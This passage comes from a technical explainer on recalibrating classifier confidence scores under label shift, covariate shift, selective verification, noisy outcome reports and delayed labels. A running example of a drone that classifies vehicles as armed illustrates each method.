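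EM's estimate also depends on the old shares the engineer enters. Suppose half of the reference vehicles are armed but the average "armed" probability is 0.55. If the engineer enters 0.50 as the old share, EM will estimate an increase even if nothing has changed. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns the original shares only if the engineer enters the average probability instead. They also prove that EM converges to the best-fitting shares, although Saerens and colleagues had warned that it might stop at a worse solution.

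### Measuring miscalibration without field labels

Before changing the scores, an engineer may want to know how wrong they are. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, estimate this from the same class ratios. For each range of scores, they take the share of reference cases that belong to the class and have a score in that range. They multiply this share by the class ratio and divide by the share of field cases in the range, which gives an estimate of how often the class occurs among those field cases.

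For the drone, 45% of the reference vehicles were armed and had an "armed" probability of 0.90. The ratio for armed vehicles is 0.4, and 26% of the field images have a probability of 0.90, so the estimate for those images is 0.45 × 0.4/0.26 = 0.69, which is 0.21 lower. The other 74% of field images have an "armed" probability of 0.10. In the reference set, 5% of vehicles were armed and had that probability, so the estimate is 0.05 × 0.4/0.74 = 0.03, which is 0.07 lower. The average gap, weighted by the share of field images, is 0.11.

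Popordanoska and colleagues compared their estimates with errors calculated from held-back labels, on a scale that squares the gaps and multiplies the result by 100. For four models that rate Amazon reviews, the true errors were between 1.25 and 4.37, and the estimates were within 0.25 of them. The estimates were less accurate for animal photographs from camera traps, where one model had a true error of 1.08 and an estimated error of 1.38. The class ratios were unreliable when there were fewer than 20 reference cases per class.

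A year later, in *LaSCal* (2024), Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues used the estimate to correct confidence scores, choosing the temperature that minimises the estimated error in the field. They compared this method with others on field data with equal numbers of each class. These figures also use squared gaps but sum the errors across all classes, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature from reference data | EM with class constants | LaSCal |
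|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Camera-trap animals | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal did much better than EM with 100 classes and moderately better on the animals, while EM did slightly better on the other two. But LaSCal needs a lot of data. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest about 4,000 cases, and with 1,000 their estimate of the calibration error was too high.

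LaSCal is also limited by using a single temperature. The drone's "armed" scores should fall to 0.69 and its "other" scores should rise to 0.97, but both start at 0.90, so any temperature would move them in the same direction. The temperature that minimises the squared gaps here is 1, which leaves every score at 0.90, so LaSCal would detect the miscalibration but could not reduce it.

An independent comparison, Moreo's *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), favoured EM. It tested 16 methods on ten datasets with four kinds of classifier. For each combination, Moreo drew 100 field samples of 250 cases with randomly chosen class mixes. EM with class constants had the best average rank, 5.48, followed by EM alone at 5.71. DMCal, a new method that finds the mix of reference score histograms that best matches the field histogram, was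 close behind at 5.77. LaSCal averaged 7.11, and Platt scaling fitted once on the reference data averaged 9.75. The small samples may have put LaSCal at a disadvantage, but a drone unit might well have no more than 250 recent images.

### Refitting on reference cases that resemble the field

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still informative about the new conditions. The engineer gives each reference image a weight equal to the density ratio, $w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which is how much more common such images are in the field than in the reference data. A second classifier can estimate this ratio by learning to tell field images from reference images. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an image a probability $d$ of coming from the field, the weight is $d/(1-d)$. The engineer then refits the temperature by minimising

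$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\bigl[-\log q_i(T)\bigr],$$

where $q_i(T)$ is the probability that the rescaled model gives to the correct class of reference image $i$.

After the drone moved from open desert to a wooded valley, vehicles in the open made up one quarter of the "armed" calls it scored at 0.90, down from three quarters. The engineer therefore gives open-ground images a weight of 1/3 and half-hidden ones a weight of 3. Refitting should then lower the score for these calls towards 0.80, the share that are correct in the valley. That score is right on average, but too low for vehicles in the open (95% correct) and too high for half-hidden ones (75% correct).

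Weighting also makes the reference data less informative, because a few images with large weights can dominate the result. The effective sample size gives the approximate number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If the engineer has 400 reference calls, 300 in the open and 100 half-hidden, these weights give an effective sample size of 171. If instead only four of the 400 showed vehicles in snow, but snow appeared in 90% of the field images, each snowy image would get a weight of 90 and each of the others about 0.1. The effective sample size would then be only five, and the new temperature would depend almost entirely on whether the model was right about four vehicles.

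If a type of field image is missing from the reference data, weighting cannot correct for it. Suppose that 30% of the vehicles in the field are trucks with zebra stripes and that no reference image shows one. The density ratio for these trucks would require division by zero, and weighting can only reproduce the other 70% of the field data. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because its formula includes only reference images. The engineer therefore also needs to check for field images that the second classifier can distinguish from reference images with near certainty.

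Moreo tested two corrections designed for covariate shift, CPCS and TransCal, on three language models he had trained to recognise positive and negative reviews. He gradually replaced the test reviews with ones from a different website. Neither correction had a better average rank than Platt scaling fitted once on the original reviews, though both beat it when the model moved from business reviews to film reviews, which Moreo considers the larger shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) presents a newer method that steadily reduced calibration error in simulations, but the simulated inputs followed simple normal or uniform distributions, unlike drone images.

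### Training the model on its own guesses

Test-time adaptation goes further than recalibration and changes the model itself as unlabelled field data arrive. Its usual aim is to make the model more accurate under the new conditions. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). After each batch of images, it changes these layers to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

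$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

which is lowest when the model gives one class a probability of 1. With two classes, raising the winning probability from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the entropy from 0.33 to 0.06, whether or not the answer is right.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves that, with two classes, minimising entropy does not favour the right answer over the wrong one. Because the entropy $H$ satisfies $H(p) = H(1-p)$, a prediction that a decoy is "armed" with probability 0.95 has the same entropy as a prediction that it is "other" with probability 0.95.

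Experiments have found the overconfidence this suggests. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) ran Tent on small photographs with added noise. The calibration error rose steadily during adaptation to three times its starting value, although the type of noise never changed. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) studied models that match images to text and found that minimising entropy raised their confidence in both right and wrong answers. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examined cases where adaptation raised a model's confidence without changing its answer. Such increases cannot improve accuracy, so they help only if the original scores were too low.

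Entropy minimisation can also fail completely, because a model that answers "other" with certainty for every vehicle has an entropy of zero. One safeguard rewards the model for spreading its answers across the classes, but this could be harmful after a ceasefire, when nine in ten vehicles really are "other". Another is to discard unreliable images, but *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) points out that this is wasteful when data are scarce, as they often are in medical imaging. The alternative objective in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* did better in the paper's own tests, lowering confidence in wrong answers but not in right ones.

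Each adaptation update also changes the network's logits, but developers fitted the temperature to the original ones. After an update, the unit is using a model that nobody has calibrated, even under the reference conditions.

### When a correction makes the scores worse

A correction that assumes the wrong kind of shift can make calibration worse. CPCS assumes covariate shift, and in the *LaSCal* experiments, where the class mix had changed, it raised one animal classifier's calibration error from 17.94 to 20.24. Conversely, Moreo found that EM, which assumes label shift, performed poorly on the reviews, where the shift was mainly in the inputs.

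Corrections can also fail when their main assumption holds. On the same animal classifier, EM with class constants raised the error to 24.83, even though the researchers had deliberately created label shift. Popordanoska and colleagues note that class ratios may be unreliable when some classes have few examples, which could explain the increase. In one of Moreo's label-shift tests, a naive Bayes classifier, a type known for poor calibration, had an error of 11.76 with ordinary Platt scaling and 35.05 with EM.

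Some departures from the assumptions are less harmful. When both the class mix and the inputs changed, LaSCal beat a temperature fitted on reference data for all eight models that Popordanoska and colleagues tested. However, the new inputs came from unfamiliar camera locations and reviewers, and nobody had chosen them to deceive the model.

The drone example shows what could happen when there is an opponent. In the last row of the table, the enemy adds one perfect decoy for every real armed vehicle. The scores are for an "armed" call.

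| What changed | Tank-like images | Right score | No correction | Label-shift correction | Covariate-shift correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 26% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Label shift | 26% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Decoys replace half of the armed vehicles | 50% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Decoys added | 63% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Under covariate shift, the label-shift correction lowers an already correct score by 21 points, which might lead operators to ignore real threats. Entropy minimisation would tend to raise the score in all four cases, although the correct score is never above 0.90.

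The added decoys produce the same images as a real increase in armed vehicles from half to two thirds of the traffic. The label-shift correction therefore raises the score to 0.95, even though fewer than half of the "armed" calls are right.

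## What is wrong with the outcome reports that do arrive?

Comparing a model's scores with outcome reports may mislead, because people check only some of the model's calls, and those calls may be right more often than the rest. The reports can also be mistaken. Collecting more reports in the same way makes the resulting estimate more precise but does not remove either error.

### The model helps to choose which cases get checked

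*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant would have failed to return if the judge doesn't release them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company, which had repayment records only for loans that its officers had approved. The company could therefore check whether a model was right to refuse one of these loans, but not whether it was right to approve a loan that an officer had refused.

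For the drone, most of the missing records are of vehicles that the model classifies as "other". The existing records look the same whether the model misses one armed vehicle in a hundred or one in three. Retraining on such records may not help. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), every case the model accepts turns out well, so the data give no reason to change the model, even though it may be arbitrarily far from the one that full labels would produce.

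In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers apply the correction to an invented cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction assumes that people without a biopsy resemble those who had one after the same scan result. It scales the 50 cancers found in 75 biopsies up to 67 among all 100 people with abnormal scans, and the 5 found in 40 biopsies up to 50 among all 400 with normal scans. On this estimate, the scan finds only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

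The corrected figure depends on very few people. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported that the test detected 100% of cases after correction. A single missed case would have lowered this to 70%. Similarly, if a patrol inspects 40 "other" vehicles and finds none armed, the model could still be missing some, because up to about 7% of the "other" vehicles could be armed.

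Verification bias can do less harm to calibration, which compares only calls with the same answer and score. In a worked example in the journal *REVSTAT*, Alonzo finds that 47% of people with a positive test have the disease, whether he counts everyone or only those whose disease status doctors verified. The figures match because only the test result influenced who got verified. A unit could check its "armed" calls scored 0.9 without inspecting any "other" vehicles, as long as only the answer and the score influence which calls get checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that such figures become biased when doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to verify. Military checks usually depend on other information, such as the weather, the distance to the target or a tip from an informant.

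### A bias that weighting can repair

Suppose the drone makes 1,000 "armed" calls with a score of about 0.9. Cloud makes the vehicles harder to classify and the results harder to check.

| Weather | Calls | Checked | Right among those checked | Weight of each check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 2 |
| Cloudy | 400 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 |

Of the 340 checked calls, 294 were right, or 86%. This is too high because most of the checks were in clear weather. Inverse-probability weighting corrects it by dividing each result by the chance that someone would check such a call:

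$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of calls, $r_i$ is 1 if call $i$ was right and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that it was checked. Each clear-weather check represents two calls and each cloudy-weather check represents ten. The estimated number of right calls is 270 × 2 + 24 × 10 = 780, so the correct score is 0.78. Its standard error is about 3 points, mostly because so few cloudy-weather calls were checked. If the model's software has weather data, the engineer can instead display 0.90 on clear days and 0.60 on cloudy ones.

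The checked calls may also come from a different front or an earlier month. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, handle this by multiplying the weight by the density ratio used for covariate shift:

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \times \frac{1}{\pi(x)}.$$

In experiments that included intensive-care records, a version of this correction tracked the true error better than correcting for only one of the two problems. The correction relies on the assumptions behind the density ratio. It also requires that every kind of case has some chance of being checked, and that whether a case is checked depends only on its recorded features. This last requirement can't be tested directly from the data.

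A more elaborate weighting method still needs such assumptions. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compared two new corrections with several established ones and found that the new ones did about as well. But in their simulations only the test result affected who got checked, as all of these methods assume.

### A bias that weighting cannot repair

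Now suppose that 700 of the 1,000 calls are right and that right calls are easier to confirm, as in the earlier example of burning ammunition. If the unit confirms the outcomes of 60% of the right calls and 10% of the wrong ones, it has 420 right calls and 30 wrong ones on record. The calls therefore appear to be right 93% of the time.

Weighting by weather does not help if the weather was the same throughout. The unit checked 45% of the calls, so every check gets a weight of 1/0.45 and the estimate is still 93%. The correct weights are 1/0.6 for right calls and 1/0.1 for wrong ones, but the unit cannot calculate these without knowing how many of the unchecked calls were right.

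The engineer can still calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy without assuming anything about the 550 unchecked calls. If all of them were wrong, 420 of the 1,000 calls were right, or 42%. If all of them were right, the total is 970, or 97%. This range is always as wide as the share of calls that nobody checked. The range of 22 to 81% for fully successful attacks in the Gulf War came from the same kind of calculation.

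An assumption about how much easier right calls are to confirm would narrow the range. Among the confirmed calls, the odds of being right are 420 to 30, or 14 to 1. If right calls are $\lambda$ times as likely to be confirmed as wrong ones, the odds among all the calls are 14/$\lambda$ to 1, so the accuracy is

$$A = \frac{14}{14+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda$ = 6, the true value in this example, the accuracy is 70%. If experts who have examined wrecks can only say $\lambda$ is between 1 and 10, the accuracy is between 58% and 93%.

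Differences between units can also help. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare a model with human decision-makers who differ in how often they allow an outcome to occur, such as judges who release defendants at different rates. D'Amour explains a tighter method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines results from two groups of decision-makers with randomly assigned cases. Suppose two units are each randomly assigned 1,000 similar calls. The first confirms 420 right and 30 wrong, as before, while the second looks harder for mistakes and confirms 350 right and 200 wrong. The first unit's records give a range of 42 to 97%, and the second's give 35 to 80%. Because the calls were assigned at random, the accuracy should be about the same for both units, so apart from sampling error it must lie between 42 and 80%.

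Often the data allow only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for decisions by people, such as judges, who may have information the algorithm lacks.

### What happens to the cases nobody checks?

Besides making scores too high, selection can cause recalibration to introduce errors. Suppose 1,000 vehicles look like ordinary trucks and 50 of them carry hidden weapons. An informant reports 40 of these 50 and also, by mistake, 20 of the 950 unarmed ones. If a patrol inspects only the 60 reported vehicles, it will find that 67% are armed. Only 1% of the other 940 are. An engineer who recalibrated on the patrol's findings would make the model rate a truck-like vehicle as probably armed, although only 5% of such vehicles are.

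Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar pattern in heart patients. They fine-tuned three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The labels showed whether patients who had an invasive heart test received a stent or bypass within ten days. Doctors sometimes order this test despite a normal ECG because of symptoms or blood results, which the models are not given. Normal ECGs may therefore be linked to disease among tested patients in a way that does not hold for other patients.

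The researchers measured how often each model ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77. Untested patients had no comparable label, so the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days, some of which had causes other than a missed diagnosis. Among these patients, the models scored only 0.38 to 0.48, which means they tended to rank patients who had an event below those who did not.

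Part of this fall may come from the change of outcome. But models that the researchers trained on another hospital's data to detect types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the same 30-day outcome. A model for unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, scored only 0.31. This pattern fits their explanation that the models had learned from the doctors' choice of whom to test. In simulations, weighting by the models' inputs alone did not prevent the reversal, but weighting by the true chance of a test did, which required the information that the models lacked. A drone unit would similarly need to record the informant's tip as well as the weather and the image.

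### What would make ePoints records usable?

Ukraine's ePoints scheme, which rewards drone crews for confirmed strikes, has kept growing. In a report by the news site Censor.NET, *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that about 95% of drone units have joined and that they hit more than 151,200 targets in March 2026. Partners already use the verified videos to train AI models.

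Training a model to recognise vehicles is different from checking its scores. If a file contains only confirmed successes, every identification in it is supposed to be right, so any model's "armed" calls will appear 100% accurate. If the file contains 420 successes and a separate log shows that the model made 1,000 calls, at least 42% of those calls were right. Without the log, the 420 successes could have come from 450 calls or 4,000.

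The reward also influences which targets crews look for. According to the Censor.NET report, the scheme raised the points for enemy personnel, and this "has delivered results". The share of each class in the file therefore depends partly on how many points each type of target earns. An engineer who used those shares to correct for label shift might mistake a change in points for a change in the enemy's forces.

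To make the records usable for calibration, units would have to log more than the successes.

| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every call, including "other", with the raw logits, displayed score and model version | Gives the total number of calls and allows engineers to refit the scores |
| Weather, distance, sensor and unit | Allows weighting when these affect both accuracy and the chance of a check |
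| Whether anyone tried to check the call, and what prompted them | Shows which calls got checked because of a tip or visible damage |
| The result, including misses, wrong identifications and unclear cases | Keeps an unknown outcome from counting as either a success or a failure |
| Who judged the result, from what evidence, and whether they saw the score | Helps to estimate how often the reports are wrong |

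Crews would also need a reason, such as a small reward for every complete record, to upload footage that currently earns them nothing. Even then, weighting would work only if the log recorded everything that affected both the outcome and the chance of a check. If it did not, engineers could still use the log to calculate a range of possible accuracies, which they cannot do from the successes alone.

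### Correcting for wrong reports

Suppose every call gets a report, but analysts working from blurred video make mistakes. Let $A$ be the share of calls that are right and $R$ the share that the reports describe as right. If analysts correctly pass a right call with probability $\alpha$ and mistakenly pass a wrong one with probability $f$, then

$$R = \alpha A + f(1-A), \quad \text{so} \quad A = \frac{R-f}{\alpha-f}.$$

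The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the true share of right calls from the share that analysts report. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) proposed it for medical screening. Suppose analysts mark 95% of right calls as right, but also 40% of wrong ones. If they report that 78.5% of calls are right, the true share is (0.785 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. A score of 0.785 would therefore be 8.5 percentage points too high.

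The analysts' error rates have to come from cases with known answers. If the analysts actually pass 30% of wrong calls, the corrected accuracy is 75% rather than 70%, and if they pass 50%, it is 63%. With 1,000 reports and known error rates, the standard error of the 70% estimate is 2.4 points. It rises to 5.2 points if the engineer has to estimate the error rates from 100 right calls and 50 wrong ones.

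*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives an example where the corrected estimate is smaller than its standard error. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive, and a second positive among them would have made the corrected estimate negative.

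The correction becomes less stable as $\alpha$ and $f$ get closer, because the reports depend less on the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this for AI systems that grade other AI systems. If analysts passed 60% of right calls and 50% of wrong ones, a one-point error in $R$ would change the estimated accuracy by ten points. If the two rates were equal, the reports would contain no information about accuracy.

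The correction also fails if nobody ever reports a mistake. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker found no defects in a batch of AI conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction could recover those defects from the checker's output. Strike reports would have the same problem if the form had no way to record a wrong identification. Every call would appear correct, and applying the correction with the drone analysts' error rates would give an impossible accuracy of 109%.

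If only some calls get reports, engineers can combine this correction with weighting. Edwards and colleagues weighted the HIV results to account for people who refused the test, then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the weather example, the weighted share of 78% would become 69% if the reports had the analysts' error rates above. But this assumes that analysts make mistakes equally often in clear and cloudy weather. If they pass 55% of wrong calls in cloudy weather, engineers have to correct each kind of weather separately, and the estimate falls to about 60%.

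### Recalibrating on corrected labels

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) applies the same correction to each label. A report of "right" normally counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $\alpha - f$ changes these to 1.09 and −0.73 for the drone's analysts. If 78.5% of the reports are "right", the corrected labels average 0.70, as before. The engineer can then recalibrate the model by fitting Platt scaling to the corrected labels or by averaging them within each score range.

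The test used four tabular datasets with known labels. Simulated annotators added errors to the labels, and the method estimated the annotators' error rates without using the true labels. The table shows the expected calibration error against the true labels.

| Data | No recalibration | Platt scaling, uncorrected labels | Platt scaling, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 0.066 | 0.123 | 0.024 |
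| Credit defaults | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.024 |
| Mortgages | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| Medical survey | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.034 |

They also tried temperature scaling and averaging within score ranges. Across the three methods and four datasets, recalibrating on uncorrected labels increased the error in 11 of 12 cases. Recalibrating on corrected labels reduced it in every case except temperature scaling on the medical survey.

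Another test used labels that real people had given to photographs, which the researchers grouped into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on the uncorrected labels reduced the apparent calibration error from 0.028 to 0.005, but calibration measured against the reference labels got worse. An engineer who used the same kind of reports to recalibrate the scores and to check them would have thought the recalibration had worked.

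### Estimating errors from several sources

The error rates of battlefield reports are often unknown because there are no confirmed cases to check them against. If several sources report on the same vehicles, their pattern of agreement may reveal both their error rates and the share of vehicles that are armed.

The Dawid-Skene method usually starts with a provisional label for each vehicle, such as the majority verdict. The engineer uses these labels to estimate the share of vehicles that are armed and each source's error rates, then uses the error rates to calculate the probability that each vehicle is armed. These probabilities replace the provisional labels, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

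For example, suppose half the vehicles are armed and each of three sources reports "armed" for 90% of armed vehicles and 20% of unarmed ones. If two sources report "armed" and one reports "other", the likelihood of these reports is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for an armed vehicle and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for an unarmed one. The probability that the vehicle is armed is therefore 0.081/0.113, or 72%. The method gives more weight to sources with lower estimated error rates, while a majority vote counts them all equally.

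Three sources can be enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the armed share and two error rates for each source. Their reports can combine in eight ways, and because the frequencies of those combinations sum to one, seven of them are independent. The sources must be better than chance, and their errors must be independent once the true class is known. Such sources agree more often than chance only because their reports all depend on the true class.

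The Hui-Walter method needs only two sources, but it also needs two groups of vehicles with different proportions armed. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the method to cattle, lists the further assumptions that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the tests' errors are independent. In the example below, the two sources are aerial analysts and radio intercepts, and the two groups are vehicles in a valley and vehicles on a road.

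| Share of vehicles | Valley | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts report "armed" | 62% | 34% |
| Intercepts indicate "armed" | 52% | 24% |
| Both indicate "armed" | 44% | 16% |

These six figures determine six unknowns: the armed share in each place and two error rates for each source. If both sources are better than chance, only one solution fits. In that solution, 60% of vehicles in the valley and 20% of those on the road are armed. Analysts miss 10% of armed vehicles and wrongly report 20% of unarmed ones as armed. For intercepts, the rates are 20% and 10%.

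Hanada and Futami point out that the two groups can be vehicles the model scored high and vehicles it scored low. The scores do not need to be calibrated, as long as the armed share differs between the groups. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui-Walter to two tumour classifiers and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones. Three of the four estimates were within about 3 points of the true rate, but the fourth was 31% when the true rate was 21%.

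### When sources share errors

Both methods can give confident but wrong answers when the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose the second source in the valley example is a headquarters log that copies every report from the aerial analysts. The two sources agree on every vehicle, so Hui-Walter estimates that both have an error rate of zero. It estimates the armed share as 62% in the valley and 34% on the road, although the true share on the road is 20%. A third source that copied the same reports would not correct these estimates and would seem to confirm them.

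Reports can also share errors without copying. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests may share errors because they measure the same substance or because they all work less well in mild cases. Similarly, if three analysts watch the same video and a perfect decoy fools all of them, Dawid-Skene treats their agreement as strong evidence that the decoy is armed. The method identifies the hidden class that best explains the reports, which may be "looks armed" instead of "armed".

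Engineers can add shared errors to the model, but they may not be able to tell from the reports which pattern of shared errors is correct. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd showing that models with different patterns can fit the same data equally well yet give different estimates of accuracy. Knowing how each report was produced therefore matters more than the fit. A wreck inspection and a radio intercept are more likely to have independent errors than two reports based on one video.

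Ignoring errors in the reports may still be worse than wrongly assuming that the errors are independent. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, that assumption biased the estimates but was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. However, those simulations represented medical tests, and copied reports could be much more strongly dependent.

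### When the score influences the label

An analyst who sees the model's answer before judging the footage is also not an independent source. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of an AI judge. People labeled cases on a form that showed the judge's verdict, which the paper says "anchors toward it". This could make the judge appear more accurate than it was.

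Time pressure could also make outcome reports less reliable. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional analyst who has three minutes to review a system's claim that a man belongs to an enemy army. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the claim. The story shows how a system's mistake could enter the records as a human confirmation, though it is not evidence of how often this happens. If engineers later used the confirmation as a label, they would count the mistake as a correct answer.

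Recalibration can make this worse. Suppose 70% of the drone's "armed" calls are right, and analysts recognise all of these but also pass a wrong call with a probability equal to the displayed score $s$. If engineers recalibrate on the reports, the next score is

$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.7 + 0.3s.$$

A score of 0.90 rises to 0.97, then to 0.99, and eventually approaches 1, although the model is no more accurate. If analysts were half as likely to pass a wrong call at each score, the score would settle at about 0.82, still 12 points too high. Analysts pass more wrong calls when the score is higher, so Rogan-Gladen with a single error rate cannot correct this properly. The same tendency breaks the assumption behind using high and low scores as the two groups in Hui-Walter.

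A unit could measure the effect by hiding the model's answer and score from analysts for a randomly chosen half of the footage. If analysts agreed with 82% of the model's calls when they saw its output and 76% when they did not, seeing the output would account for about 6 percentage points, apart from sampling error. Engineers could then use only the judgements that analysts recorded before seeing the model's output, though they would still need to correct for the analysts' own mistakes.

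## How can scores be recalibrated when labels arrive late?

A late label describes conditions at the time of the prediction, which may have changed by the time the label arrives. Labels that reveal mistakes may also take longer to arrive than labels that confirm predictions, which makes the model look too accurate on the newest records. The methods for handling both problems build on online recalibration, which adjusts the scores one case at a time. Its basic form assumes that each label arrives before the next case.

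### Updating the scores after every label

Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, turn Platt scaling into an online method. They add a step called calibeating, a technique from Foster and Hart, to correct errors that an S-shaped curve cannot. If the drone's score is the probability that a vehicle is armed, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The classifier gives a new vehicle a raw probability, which the software converts into a logit $z$.
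2. The software calculates $\sigma(az+b)$ with the current values of $a$ and $b$.
3. It finds which of ten equal ranges the result falls into and displays the share of earlier vehicles in that range that were armed.
4. When the label arrives, the software adds it to the record for that range and adjusts $a$ and $b$ slightly to make the correct answer more probable.

Suppose step 2 gives 0.84. If 40 earlier vehicles had results between 0.8 and 0.9 and 28 of them were armed, the software displays 0.70. If the new vehicle turns out to be unarmed, the armed share falls to 28/41, and the next vehicle in that range gets a score of 0.68.

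Gupta and Ramdas tested the method without step 3 on artificial streams of 6,000 cases, using a model trained on the first 1,000. In one stream, the inputs drifted until the model's predictions were the opposite of the truth. The method reversed them, which restored high accuracy. Earlier in the stream, the model's errors had followed a pattern that no S-shaped curve could correct, so the method could do little except make less confident predictions, between 0.2 and 0.4.

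They also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single pair $(a,b)$ chosen with hindsight. The loss on each case is −log $q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct answer. If $T$ is the number of cases and $B$ is the largest allowed value of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, one version of the method satisfies

$$R_T \le 22\,B \log(BT)$$

for any sequence of labels, provided that the raw scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99. With $B$ = 2, this is at most 0.33 per case after 1,000 cases and 0.044 after 10,000. By comparison, displaying 0.5 for every vehicle costs 0.69 per case. Low regret does not ensure calibration, because even the best fixed curve may be miscalibrated. The ranges in step 3 address this.

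### What long-run calibration leaves out

An enemy who can predict the displayed score can still make this procedure's scores badly wrong by sending a decoy whenever the drone will display more than 0.5 and a real armed vehicle otherwise. Any method without randomness has this weakness.

Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that randomising the scores can overcome this problem. Suppose vehicles scored 0.50 have been armed more than 50% of the time, and vehicles scored 0.55 less than 55% of the time. If the next vehicle is armed, displaying 0.55 improves the record and displaying 0.50 worsens it. If the vehicle is unarmed, the effects are reversed. If the software chooses between the two scores at random, with suitable odds, the enemy can't make the record much worse on average. An operator would hardly notice the difference of 0.05.

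The resulting guarantee covers the average over a long sequence, even if the enemy chooses each vehicle after seeing all the earlier scores. It does not cover the next vehicle or a short campaign. For example, suppose the software displays 0.80 on 1,000 "armed" calls, and 90% of the first 500 and 70% of the last 500 are right. The calibration error over the whole sequence is zero, but the scores are 10 points too high in the second half.

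Calibration alone is also too weak a goal, because a method can achieve it by always displaying roughly the overall share of armed vehicles. Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) therefore studied how to calibrate a model's scores while keeping them almost as predictive as the originals.

### How many labels does it take?

Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, give an algorithm that keeps the calibration error at or below a target $\varepsilon$, on average over its random choices, and raises the mean squared error of the scores by at most $\varepsilon^2$. The number of cases it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Kuleshov and Ermon's method needed a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^8$, which a later method had already reduced to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

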